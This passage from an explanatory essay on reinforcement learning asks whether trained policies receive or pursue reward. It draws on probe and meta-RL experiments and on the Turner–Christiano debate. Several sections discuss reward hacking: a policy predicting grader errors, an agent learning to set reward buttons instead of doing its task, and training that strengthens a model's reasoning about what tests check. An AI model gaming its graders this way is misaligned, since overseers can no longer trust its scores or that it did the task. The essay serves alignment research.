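| GSM8K | reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | recall of facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
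| EntityQuestions | recall of facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Setting the selected neurons in layer 5 to zero reduced accuracy on MATH500 to 1.2%. Average accuracy across four layers fell to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when the same number of random neurons were set to zero. Zeroing neurons chosen with a probe for predicting the next token also made no difference.

These neurons are important for solving problems, but this doesn't show that they represent reward. Any neuron the model needs to solve a problem may also help predict whether it will succeed. For example, if a neuron tracked whether the model had understood the question, setting it to zero would ruin the answers and its activation would predict correctness, even if nothing in the model represented a score. The contrast with factual recall doesn't settle whether the neurons represent reward, because a long chain of reasoning gives an early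 error more chances to spoil the answer.

Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. They don't know how much the selected neurons would change if they trained the probe on different answers, or how much these neurons overlap with coordinates that simply have large activations. They also thank Nell Watson, who ran a preregistered independent replication, for improving their understanding of the results.

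A second set of neurons tracks changes in the chance of success while the model is writing. Xu and colleagues had the model continue several times from the end of each paragraph, counted how often it reached the right answer, and trained another probe to predict how this success rate changed from one paragraph to the next. They call the neurons this probe relies on "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. In one example, a neuron's activation peaked when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a mistake.

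The average relationship was much weaker than the examples suggest. In the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.28 across all layers, counting only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. The best probes still improved accuracy when Xu and colleagues used them to pick the highest-rated of four candidates for each paragraph. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

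The measured changes have the same form as the TD errors that a critic supplies in training, but here the researchers calculated them and the model never received them.

### How much the actor needs to know about reward

The reader concluded that the actor gets all the information *it needs* about the reward. Garcin and colleagues use an imaginary assembly line to show how little information that may be. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It earns a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part.

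The actor only has to distinguish good parts from defective ones. The critic needs the number of parts left, because each one is a chance to earn more. This number predicts the return perfectly, but it is almost useless for earning it because it doesn't indicate whether the current part is defective. The best policy for an actor given only this number would be to reject every part so that the episode didn't end early.

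To choose an action, the actor needs to distinguish situations that call for different actions, but it doesn't need any information about reward. It could learn to make these distinctions from advantages alone, and a shared critic may make the learning easier or harder. The reader's argument shows that reward can shape a policy through the critic's errors as well as through advantages, which can leave the policy with features that predict its return. But it doesn't show that the policy receives its reward or uses those features to seek reward.

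## Systems in which the policy does receive reward as an input

Designers could easily add reward to the policy's input. The trash robot would need one extra input number. Before each action, the training computer would send the robot the reward for its previous action, and the network would compute $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, r_{t-1})$.

For the trash robot, this number would be useless, since it is 0 at every step until the episode ends. But suppose there are two bins. Each morning the person picks one at random and presses the button only for trash in that bin, and the robot gets ten tries before the next choice. The camera images don't show which bin the person picked. A robot that could remember which bin it used and whether a 1 followed could choose correctly after one try, while a robot that never received the reward would choose correctly only half the time, no matter how long it trained.

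### Recurrent policies that read their last reward

Remembering past rewards requires a *recurrent network*, which carries a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, from one step to the next. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current input, and then computes the action probabilities from the new hidden state:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1}), \qquad \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

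The weights θ can stay fixed while *h* changes, so the same camera image can lead to different actions after different rewards.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a policy of this kind to learn new tasks quickly. Its input at each step is the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag for whether an episode has just ended. The policy trains on a long series of randomly generated tasks, with several episodes of each. Its hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when the task changes. TRPO trains the policy to maximize the total reward over all the episodes of a task, not just one.

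The system therefore learns in two ways, which *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of this research, describes as slow learning through changes to the weights and fast learning through changes to the hidden state. The survey also points out that maximizing reward over several episodes gives the policy a reason to explore early, because what it learns in the first episode can increase its reward in later ones. The exploration therefore doesn't have to be programmed in.

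*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used nearly the same design with an actor-critic algorithm and called it *deep meta-reinforcement learning*. The training algorithm uses each reward to change the network's weights, and the network also receives it as an input at the next step.

Reward inputs also appear in agents built for other purposes. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih et al., 2016) introduced UNREAL, an agent for Atari games and three-dimensional mazes. Its recurrent layer takes the processed screen image, the previous action and the latest reward. The policy therefore receives reward as an input, and reward also determines its updates. UNREAL also learns to predict from three recent frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero, and the errors in this prediction train the image-processing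 layers that the policy shares. UNREAL reached 87% of expert human performance in the mazes, compared with 54% for a simpler agent, but both agents had the reward input, so the comparison doesn't measure how much it helped.

A recurrent network doesn't necessarily receive reward, though. The recurrent actor-critic agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) received only the current frame at each step. You also can't tell from the algorithm's name whether the network receives reward. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a training system in which many copies of an agent send logs of states, actions and rewards to a central learner. Its policy network for Atari games has no recurrent layer and takes in the four most recent frames, but the same algorithm could train a network with a reward input.

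| System | Input to the policy network | Past reward as a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | state, last action, last reward, end-of-episode flag | yes |
| Wang and colleagues, slot-machine tasks | last action, last reward, step number | yes |
| Wang and colleagues, image task | screen image, last action, last reward | yes |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | screen image, last action, last reward | yes |
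| Espeholt and colleagues, Atari games | four latest screen images | no |
| Greydanus and colleagues | latest screen image, plus the network's memory | no |

### A slot machine whose better arm changes

In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms, each of which pays out with some unknown probability. One of Turner's critics uses a bandit to argue that a policy-gradient algorithm can train a policy that itself adjusts to reward. Suppose there are two arms. The good one pays 1 on 80% of pulls and the bad one pays 1 on 20%, with a 2% chance that they swap before each pull.

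A network with no inputs can only learn a fixed probability for each arm. If REINFORCE trains it while the left arm is good, it might end up like the earlier two-action policy with logits of (4, −4), which almost always picks left. If training stops and the arms then swap, the network will keep choosing left and receive 0.2 per pull instead of 0.8.

Resuming training doesn't help much. The network now picks the right arm only about once in 3,000 pulls, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the average update lowers the left logit by about 0.00002 per pull. The arms swap every 50 pulls on average, so they swap many times before the network changes noticeably. Over a long period each arm is good half the time, and every fixed policy earns an average of 0.5.

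A recurrent network that receives its last action and reward can do better. To see how much the rewards reveal, let *q* be the probability that the arm the agent has been pulling is now the bad one. Before each pull, the possible swap changes it to

$$q' = 0.98\,q + 0.02\,(1-q).$$

If the pull then fails to pay, Bayes' rule gives

$$q_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.8\,q'}{0.8\,q' + 0.2\,(1-q')},$$

because the bad arm fails 80% of the time and the good one 20%. Starting from certainty that the arm is good, a run of failures has this effect:

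| Failure in a row | Probability of the bad arm before the pull | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| second | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| third | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The agent should switch after the third failure, when the other arm has become more likely to give a reward. If the third pull had been rewarded, the probability would have dropped to about 0.10 and the agent should have stayed. It never needs to try the other arm just for information, because a failure on one arm is as informative as a success on the other.

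A recurrent network can store something like *q* in its hidden state and follow this rule with frozen weights. Policies that use past rewards in this way get more reward, so REINFORCE's updates tend to favor them without calculating any of these probabilities, provided that the network can represent such policies and training goes well. The network might instead learn something cruder than Bayes' rule, such as a running count of failures, and act almost the same.

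### Experiments with and without the reward input

Wang and colleagues tested several tasks of this type. In the simplest, each episode had two new arms, whose unrelated payout probabilities stayed the same for 100 pulls. After 20,000 training episodes, they set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes. It did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, and somewhat worse than the Gittins index, a strategy that is optimal for this kind of problem. These results come from the best 5 of 100 training configurations, so a typical run would presumably do worse.

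When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input but still gave every reward to the training algorithm, performance fell to chance on all the bandit tasks. This clearly shows that reward as an input and reward as an update signal have different functions. The result is expected, since without the reward input the network has no way to distinguish one pair of arms from another.

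Another task resembled the switching bandit, but the payout probabilities changed often in some episodes and rarely in others. Only the history of rewards showed which kind of episode it was. A standard learning rule fitted to the trained network's choices gave a higher effective learning rate in the episodes with frequent changes. The learning rate for the network's weights was zero throughout the test.

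The network can also use the size of a reward as information unrelated to how good the action was. In a task with eleven arms, one arm always gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the eleventh gave a small reward that identified the best arm. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant that arm 2 was the best. On the first of five pulls, the informative arm gave 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others gave 1.4. The trained network pulled the informative arm first and then the best arm four times, for a total of about 20.5. A policy that repeated whichever action had just given a high reward would not have done this.

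A task from neuroscience also tests whether the agent uses the structure of its environment. One starting action usually leads to room A and occasionally to room B, and the other action does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the agent takes the action that usually leads to A, but ends up in B and gets a reward. An agent that only repeats rewarded actions would choose the same action again, while one that takes the layout into account would choose the other action, because it leads to B more often. The trained network chose the other action, although the actor-critic algorithm that trained it has no model of the rooms. Wang and colleagues caution that there are other possible explanations for this pattern. When the reward input was withheld, the network again performed at chance.

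In their most elaborate task, the agent saw two unfamiliar images and received a reward of 1 for looking at one of them and −1 for looking at the other. Successful agents guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from the second trial on, with images they had never seen in training and with their weights frozen. Even with the better of two network designs, only 43% of training runs reached the best possible performance.

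Duan and colleagues obtained comparable results on bandits. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, their policy earned 83.5 on average, about the same as the 82.8 of the Gittins index, while random choices earned 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, less than the index's 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when they trained it to imitate the index's choices, so it was capable of a better learning procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found.

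All these policies use reward in their forward passes, and with frozen weights they change their behavior to earn more of it. They are therefore reward-maximizers, at least behaviorally, within the tasks they were trained on. Whether they aim for reward is less clear. In a bandit, the last reward is the only evidence about which arm is good, so a policy that aims to pick the good arm and a policy that aims to increase the reward number would use the same input and make the same choices.

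### A game that displays its score

Reward can also enter the observation unintentionally. Many Atari games show the score on the screen, and the reward is usually the change in score. A policy that sees the whole screen can, in principle, read its score so far and work out the latest reward by comparing two successive frames.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) investigated whether an agent uses the score displayed on screen. Their actor-critic agent played Amidar, a Pac-Man-like game in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. They started from *saliency maps*, which indicate how much each part of an image influences a network's output. Greydanus and colleagues' version blurs one small patch at a time and measures how much the outputs change. In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure.

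Atrey and colleagues then altered the displayed score in four ways and let the agent play:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it at every step.

Each condition had 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, typically because the agent died early. The size of the effect varied, and the researchers single out the two conditions in which the score jumped around as degrading performance. So the policy used the displayed score, or at least the pixels that made it up.

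The agent may have used the score without pursuing it. Atrey and colleagues suggest that it could have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or that it could have built something like a lookup table. Amidar is deterministic, so if the agent plays the same way each time, it reaches the same place with the same score. A rule such as "when the display shows 120, turn left" would therefore work. With such a rule, the agent uses the score as a clock, and the rule fails when someone tampers with the display. The early deaths fit this explanation well.

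The altered screens may also have affected the agent because they were unfamiliar. They showed combinations of score and position that had never come up in training, and neural networks often behave badly on unfamiliar images, whatever they use the pixels for. A test of whether the agent pursues the score would need to give it a choice between raising the displayed number and earning real points, and none of the four conditions did so.

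The saliency maps did not help decide between these explanations. In all four conditions they looked much the same as in normal play, even when the agent was doing much worse. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.27.

### Networks that take a desired return

The *Decision Transformer* (2021) receives a return as input before it has earned any reward. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and treats a logged episode as a sequence. Each step in the sequence consists of the return from that step to the end of the episode, then the observation, then the action. During training, the network learns to predict each logged action from everything before it. This is supervised learning, so no advantage scales the update.

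To use the network, someone specifies the return they want. If they ask for 90 points and the first action earns 10, the software lowers the request to 80 for the next step. Because of this subtraction, the actual rewards affect the policy's input while it acts.

Suppose the trash robot's log contains both successful and failed attempts. A Decision Transformer trained on it should act like the successful attempts when given a target return of 1, and like the failed ones when given 0. Reward is literally an input to this policy, but a lower target makes it perform worse by design. In the discussion under his post, Ringer agreed that Decision Transformers "get" reward, though he groups them with generative models rather than with systems that want reward.

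Asking for a very high return doesn't always produce the best policy. Suppose that a safe action always earns 1, a gamble earns 10 with a probability of 5% and otherwise nothing, and the log contains equal numbers of each. Every logged return of 10 came from the gamble, so a network that has learned the log perfectly will always gamble when asked for 10, and will earn 0.5 on average. When asked for 1, it will choose the safe action and earn 1. The network imitates the actions that preceded a given return, even if that return came from luck, and doesn't calculate which action has the higher average return.

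### Predicted rewards in MuZero's search

The same discussion left open whether predicted rewards enter the search in MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning ahead with a learned model. Ringer thought the search "wants" plans that score well according to a value network, which is trained on reward but isn't reward. A reader couldn't remember whether the search also uses predicted rewards, but thought that if it did, it would be fair to say the overall policy wants reward.

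They do enter it. MuZero's network turns the recent observations into a hidden state. Given that state and a possible action, a second part of the network predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third part outputs action probabilities and a value for any hidden state. The search tries out many sequences of actions in this learned model. For a sequence of *n* actions, it adds up the predicted rewards $\hat r$ and the value $\hat v$ at the end:

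$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma^{k-1}\, \hat r_k + \gamma^n\, \hat v_n.$$

The average of these totals for an action becomes that action's estimated value, and the rule that decides which action to explore next combines this estimate with a bonus for actions that the search has tried less often. (This rule is the "upper confidence bound" that the reader had in mind.)

For example, suppose one plan has predicted rewards of 0 and 1 and ends in a state with a value of 3, while another has predicted rewards of 0 and 0 and ends in a state with a value of 3.5. Without discounting, the totals are 4 and 3.5, so the search favors the first plan. If it used only the final values, it would favor the second. Predicted rewards matter mainly in Atari games, because the three board games give no reward before the end and the search there depends on the values.

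These numbers are still predictions. On Atari, the network receives recent frames and actions as input, and the actual rewards serve only as training targets. If the game's rewards changed after training, MuZero's search would keep planning for the old ones, just as the network without inputs kept pulling the old arm. The recurrent bandit policies, by contrast, receive actual rewards but may not explicitly predict future ones. MuZero's search does explicitly rank plans by predicted reward, and nothing in REINFORCE or PPO builds such a calculation into a policy. In this respect, the reader's conclusion holds for the network and the search together. The network alone computes its action probabilities in a single forward pass, and training moves them toward the search's choices.

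### Test results and scores in a language model's context

A language model can get information about its reward without a dedicated reward input, because anything written into its context becomes part of its observation. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, and its grader gives a reward of 1 if all twelve of the project's tests pass and 0 otherwise. Partway through, the agent runs the tests, and the output "9 passed, 3 failed" enters its context. The reward that the training algorithm will use doesn't exist yet, but the agent now has strong evidence that it would get 0 if it stopped. After a run with twelve passes, it would have equally strong evidence that it would get 1.

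How close seeing test output comes to observing the reward depends on the grader. The output determines the reward if the grader runs exactly the same tests, but it is only a clue if the grader also runs hidden tests. Careful programmers also run tests, so an agent that keeps working until the tests pass may be using them to find out whether the bug is gone, whether the reward is coming, or both.

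The score for a whole answer comes too late to influence that answer, but it can influence a later attempt. If the set-up adds each attempt and its score to the context before prompting the model for another, the model is in much the same situation as the policy of Duan and colleagues. The growing text carries information from earlier attempts, as the hidden state does in their policy, and the model can change its behavior while its weights stay fixed. This is one form of *in-context reinforcement learning*.

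In the bandit experiments, a recurrent network with random initial weights has to learn what its reward input means. A language model has already been trained on many texts in which someone gets a grade or a complaint and then revises their work, so it may respond sensibly to a score before any reinforcement learning. An improvement over several scored attempts therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught the model to use scores, or even that the scores helped, since a second attempt with the first attempt in its input may be better anyway. A fair test would compare the model's results with real scores to its results with shuffled or missing ones, much as Wang and colleagues withheld the reward input from their network.

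### The experiment that Hubinger proposed

In an experiment Hubinger proposed, an agent trains with its previous reward in its observation. At test time, researchers would change the observed reward, rather than just remove it, and check whether the agent continues with the original task or starts to pursue whatever behavior increases the altered reward. A commenter suggested that an agent without direct access to its rewards during training seems less likely to become a reward-maximizer, and an experiment like this could begin to test that.

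No published study seems to train an agent with a reward input and then make that input conflict with the original task, but researchers have done parts of this experiment. Duan et al., Wang et al. and Jaderberg et al. all trained agents with their previous reward as an input. Atrey et al. changed a displayed score and observed the effect, but the score was on the screen only incidentally, and the agent could not gain by following it.

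The choice of task would matter a great deal, because in a bandit the outcome is almost certain in advance. If the display showed 1 for an arm that paid nothing, a policy trained like those of Wang and colleagues would presumably choose that arm, because the display is its only evidence of which arm pays. A better test would use a task in which the agent can see for itself whether it has succeeded. For example, a version of the trash robot could collect many cans per episode and receive the latest reward as an extra input. In training, a 1 would appear whenever a can landed in the bin. At test time, the 1 would appear whenever the robot touched the wall.

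If the robot kept collecting cans, its reward input would have little effect on what it does. This could easily happen, because the camera image in training already contained everything the robot needed. The robot would be more likely to go to the wall if its training had included tasks that changed, as with the two bins, because it would then have had a reason to use the reward input. But a robot that went to the wall might only have learned to repeat whatever came before a 1. To find out whether it was pursuing the reward number itself, researchers would have to offer it other ways of getting a 1, including some it had never tried and could only work out from what it knew.

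## Whether a policy that never receives reward can still want it

Most policies trained with REINFORCE or PPO have no reward input, so it is tempting to conclude that they cannot want reward. In the version of his post on his own website, Ringer (2023) comes close to this. He writes that a model's learned goal will obviously be something other than getting more reward, and adds, "The model doesn't even see the reward!" Written out as an argument, the inference is:

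1. The policy never receives its reward.
2. An agent cannot come to want something that it never receives.
3. Therefore, the policy will not want reward.

The trouble is with the claim that an agent can't come to want what it never receives.

### Wanting without receiving

People often want outcomes that they will never observe. Someone who writes a will may want their grandchildren to have enough money after they die. To want this, the person needs an idea of the outcome and beliefs about which actions lead to it, but doesn't need to see it happen. Receiving something as input also doesn't imply wanting it. A Decision Transformer takes a target return as input and plays badly when that target is low, so nothing suggests that it prefers high returns.

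The claim would also imply that dogs can't want biscuits. As a reader pointed out under *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a dog's brain never gets the biscuit, which goes to the stomach. The brain only gets signals from the tongue and nose, and these cause it to rearrange itself. Dogs evidently do want biscuits, so the wanted thing need not enter the brain. But a dog tastes the biscuit and can remember the taste, while a policy without a reward input has nothing comparable. The example therefore doesn't show that a system could come to want something it has never perceived in any way.

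A thought experiment from the discussion of Turner's essay comes closer to the policy's situation. Aliens hold a human captive and train the captive to predict alien text. After each wrong prediction, the aliens operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely next time. The captive notices that the instructor has left the answer key in view, and copies from it to finish the training sooner. The procedure doesn't require the captive to receive a score. The captive doesn't value the score for its own sake, but tries to score well because they understand what the scores are used for.

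A more plausible premise is that an agent cannot want something it has no concept of. This may well rule out wanting reward for the small trash robot, but not for a language model that has read about reward. Whether a policy can want reward then depends on what it knows, which we can't determine from a list of its inputs.

Updates can also strengthen reward-directed behavior in a policy that has no reward input. Suppose a language model predicts what the grader will accept and writes that. If the prediction is right, the training algorithm receives the reward, computes a positive advantage for the answer, and updates the policy to make this way of answering more likely.

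Ringer is more careful in the comments under his post than in his remark about seeing. The post also says that reinforcement learning obviously exerts selection pressure toward a model whose internal goal is highly correlated with the overseer's reward. A reader objected that this depends on which models lie near the current one in weight space. Ringer replied that he only meant such a model would score highly. He called it very much an open question whether gradient descent is likely to reach that model, which is the point Turner and his critics disagree about.

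### Turner's argument from the order of learning

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner asks what the updates strengthen and when in training. His argument doesn't depend on the policy's lack of a reward input. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. His example is someone who would rather have the reward from eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. Since the definition is about choices, an agent could meet it without representing reward explicitly.

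Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, and the brain's learning process makes the thoughts that led to the pizza more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts might be that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see the friends, and hardly any of them are about reward. Similarly, when the trash robot picks up a can, its network is probably computing things about the can and the gripper, so the updates build a policy that responds to cans.

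Now suppose the robot has become far more capable and works out that the button triggers updates. It could press the button itself, but its decision-making developed while it was collecting trash, and pressing the button collects none. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because an update after a press would make it more likely to press again, and it could end up pressing the button all day instead of collecting trash.

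Turner has withdrawn the general claim that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but this argument depends only on the weaker claim that updates tend to build on concepts the network already has. He suggests, for example, that an animal that runs from wolves can easily learn to run from bears. The weaker claim is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the policy-gradient formula.

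The order of events matters, because if the robot bumped into the button in its first week, the update would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee the effects of pressing it. He also accepts that a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may become more of a reward optimizer, because the reward also reinforces that thought.

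When asked why an agent new to a task wouldn't think about reward from the start, Turner replied in 2022 that one might as well ask why a robot trained in a blue room doesn't think, "If I put the trash away, the wall will be blue." He answered the objection that training selects for high reward by pointing out that evolution selected for leaving many descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the robot earns a reward exactly when it reaches the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, every update toward reward is also an update toward reaching red objects.

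Turner does expect intelligent agents to have some values concerning reward, though weaker, secondary ones. In 2023 he restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't learn a model of the environment to plan with. For other systems, he thinks the key factor is probably how much of the computation comes from search when the agent acts.

Two of Turner's own remarks count against his argument. He notes that if training covers many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them could reinforce thoughts about reward, while thoughts about mazes help only with mazes. Language models get this kind of varied training. He also writes in a footnote that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is close to reward in the relevant sense,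 which Turner says he doesn't know, then most people in his example would choose something close to reward over the pizza itself. This makes human psychology weaker support for his view than the rest of the essay suggests, although one such choice doesn't make anyone a reward optimizer.

### Christiano's reply that predicting the grader pays

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied that training gives a direct reason to expect policies that pursue reward. A system that understands the world well will tend to earn more by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by simply trying to do the task. Gradient descent favors policies that earn more, so he usually expects it to find reward-pursuing policies over time. He agreed that it won't find the best possible policy, but he didn't see why it should fail to find one that pursues reward.

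For example, suppose a chair partly hides the bin, so the person with the button sometimes doesn't notice that a can has landed. A robot that takes the shortest route earns a reward in 95% of its episodes. A robot that predicts when the person will press the button approaches from the side the person can see, and earns one in 99%. Suppose also that a single logit determines the probability *p* that the policy uses the second strategy. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to that logit is

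$$p(1-p)(0.99 - 0.95).$$

This derivative is always positive, so the average update favors predicting the person, as Christiano expects. At *p* = 0.5 it equals 0.01. At *p* = 0.001 it is about 0.00004, because the policy almost never tries the strategy and the log contains little evidence that it works. Real networks don't keep two complete strategies behind one logit, but the formula shows why the two sides can expect different results from the same algorithm, since Christiano's point is about the derivative's sign and much of Turner's answer is about its size.

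Turner answered with the example of an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and then comes to a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. The agent may stay out of the maze if it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. If it stays out, no blueberry appears in the log, so no update favors blueberries.

Another participant found this combination of abilities bizarre. They argued that an agent that can predict such a large update has in effect predicted a large reward, and that a planning system such as EfficientZero, a relative of MuZero, would go for the blueberry. Someone else replied that an agent might predict the reward correctly and still choose by a learned value function that ranks plans differently. Each seems right about a different design. EfficientZero and MuZero rank plans by predicted reward,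 while a policy trained with PPO need not act on what it can predict about reward.

Christiano also doubted that exploration matters much in ordinary training. Unless the designers take extraordinary care, rewards don't match the task perfectly, so even ordinary episodes will include cases where the reward doesn't reflect how well the agent did the task. The robot behind the chair only has to drop cans from different sides often enough for the difference to show up in its rewards.

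This is probably the strongest objection to Turner's original argument, because graders for language models make many mistakes. If a test suite accepts some wrong programs and rejects some right ones, a policy that predicts what the test suite will accept can outscore one that predicts correctness. Turner's comparison with red objects works only where the task and the reward always coincide. The objection still leaves open how the policy will earn the extra reward. A network could learn "drop cans on the side facing the window" without representing the person or the button, and training would reward this rule just as much.

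They also disagreed about how far Turner's argument extends. Christiano asked why, on the same reasoning, GPT-3 would ever learn to use the meanings of words instead of statistical associations between them. At the start of training it wasn't using meanings, so there was nothing to strengthen. Turner replied that an agent learning to leave a maze has to tell exits from walls, because the right action depends on the difference, but that it doesn't need to represent a number in the training computer's memory. That answers the objection for mazes with perfect rewards, but where the grader makes predictable mistakes, the best action also depends on the grader.

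Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, shares Christiano's view of where the burden of proof lies. In her appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, published on the blog Cold Takes, she says she thinks that expecting a powerful model not to try to look good to its graders amounts to claiming that we understand one particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. She would be more confident in this if researchers had often predicted such shortfalls correctly, for instance that a model would approach purple objects because that goal is more natural for gradient descent. This seems a fair demand of anyone who is confident that reward-seeking won't arise. Someone who only says that it won't *necessarily* arise needs less evidence, and one researcher in the discussion suggested weakening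 Turner's claim in that way.

### The buttons at the end of the episode

Another reader proposed a thought experiment to make the disagreement concrete. An agent in a simple grid world does an easy task near its starting point. Some time later, in a distant part of the grid, an automatic system sets a row of buttons, and the pattern of the buttons at the end of the episode determines the reward. In 99% of episodes, the system sets a pattern whose reward matches how well the agent did the task. In the other 1%, it sets one that gives a random reward. The rule that connects patterns to rewards is too complicated for the agent to guess quickly.

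Suppose the reward is always 0 or 1 and the random rewards are fair coin tosses. An agent that does the task every time and leaves the buttons alone earns 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 on average. An agent that sets the buttons correctly earns 1, whether or not it does the task. Complete control of the reward therefore adds only 0.005 per episode.

What the agent would learn depends on how much reward it gets from pressing buttons at random before it has learned the right pattern. If only a tenth of the patterns give a reward, random pressing earns 0.1 on average and leaves the agent 0.895 worse off. A policy-gradient algorithm will then quickly make pressing less likely, long before the agent could have learned the right pattern. If 99% of the patterns give a reward, random pressing earns 0.99 on average, so the agent loses almost nothing by trying.

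The reader made three predictions:

| Kind of agent | Random fiddling gives very bad rewards | Random fiddling does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| plain gradient descent on the policy | learns the task and almost never manipulates the buttons | a sizeable fraction of agents learn to use the buttons instead of doing the task |
| planning with a learned model, such as EfficientZero | a sizeable fraction learn to use the buttons | – |
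| built to explore hard problems, such as Agent57 | much more successful at learning to set the buttons for the extra reward | – |

(The dashes mark cases for which the reader gave no separate prediction.)

Turner said these sounded like predictions he would make. He claimed that if the button is hard to reach and the agent doesn't stumble on it early, the agent won't want to press it by the time it is smart enough to understand it. The reader disagreed about Agent57, a DeepMind system for Atari games, and thought it would go for the buttons as soon as it worked out how to use them. In the reader's view, the changes that let an agent solve games with very rare rewards are much the same as those that make it act as though reward motivates it.

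The example is useful because both agree on most of the outcomes but describe the agents' motives differently. None of the agents needs a reward input. Whether they end up at the buttons depends on how harmful early mistakes are and how the designers make the agents explore.

### Policies that optimize reward inside a model-free algorithm

The writer Gwern Branwen argued that Turner's claim fails even when restricted to model-free methods, because a policy need not share the properties of the algorithm that trains it. A model-free algorithm such as REINFORCE can train a policy that learns from rewards and plans to get more, as the recurrent policy does in the switching bandit. Evolution cannot plan or model anything, he noted, but it produced people who want to win at Go and think ahead to do it.

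This is a good objection to any argument that moves directly from "REINFORCE doesn't plan for reward" to "its policies don't either". It is weaker against Turner's argument about the order of learning. In the bandit, choosing the better arm is the same as getting more reward, and in Turner's terms there is no task separate from reward for the policy to prefer. A policy that performs perfectly there could still fail to be a reward optimizer in a setting where doing the task and getting reward require different actions.

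The recurrent policy also received past rewards as an input, so it is not a policy that never receives reward. Gwern's argument doesn't depend on this. He adds that if an input indicated which arm had the reward, training would teach the policy to follow it, and the policy could then switch arms without first experiencing a failure. Such a policy needs only evidence about where reward will be, much like a coding agent that reads the grader's test file.

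### How much of this people already knew

Several researchers thought Turner was attacking a mistake that few of their colleagues still made. Hubinger, who co-wrote a 2019 paper about systems that training turns into optimizers with their own goals, said the paper was extremely explicit that nobody knew how to get an agent that optimizes a specified reward function. He said most serious alignment researchers understood the distinction by 2022. A co-author added that the paper's account of how a trained system might deceive its trainers already depends on updates strengthening what a model does, whatever its goal. This co-author considered the paper's use of "objective" for reward a choice of words.

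Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, said the essay reminded him of an earlier change in his own thinking, but he thought Turner had stated the point far too strongly. By calling all reasoning from reward optimization suspect, Turner assumed that other people had used the premise in the mistaken way. Ngo suggested looking first for readings on which their arguments still work.

Turner replied that people who said they knew the point kept making statements that contradicted it. He was an example himself, since he wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory and still believed that trained agents aim at reward. Both sides may be right, because people can accept a distinction when it is stated and then forget it during another argument. Whether the point was new doesn't affect whether a given policy will want reward.

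A reviewer who had agreed with Turner that reward is not by definition the target later retracted the review, then reinstated it with a clarification. The reviewer now considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely and worried that readers had taken the review to say the opposite. The two views are consistent, because reward-seeking can be likely even if the training algorithm doesn't guarantee it.

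### What pretraining changes

In his original argument, Turner assumed that an agent learns its task first and learns about reward much later. This is a reasonable guess for a robot that starts with random weights, but a language model goes through *pretraining* before any reinforcement learning. In pretraining, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including explanations of reinforcement learning, stories about AIs that chase reward and complaints about badly designed tests. It can therefore have learned what graders and rewards are before its first reward-based update.

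Suppose a pretrained model writes many answers to a programming problem, and one includes the sentence "The tests probably check only the final number." If that answer passes and most of the others fail, it gets a positive advantage under GRPO, and the update makes both the code and the sentence about the tests more probable. If such sentences don't help, they will appear about equally often in passing and failing answers, and their effects will tend to cancel. But if thinking about the tests raises the pass rate, the updates will strengthen it. By Turner's own account of learning, training can then build on thoughts about reward just as it builds on thoughts about cans.

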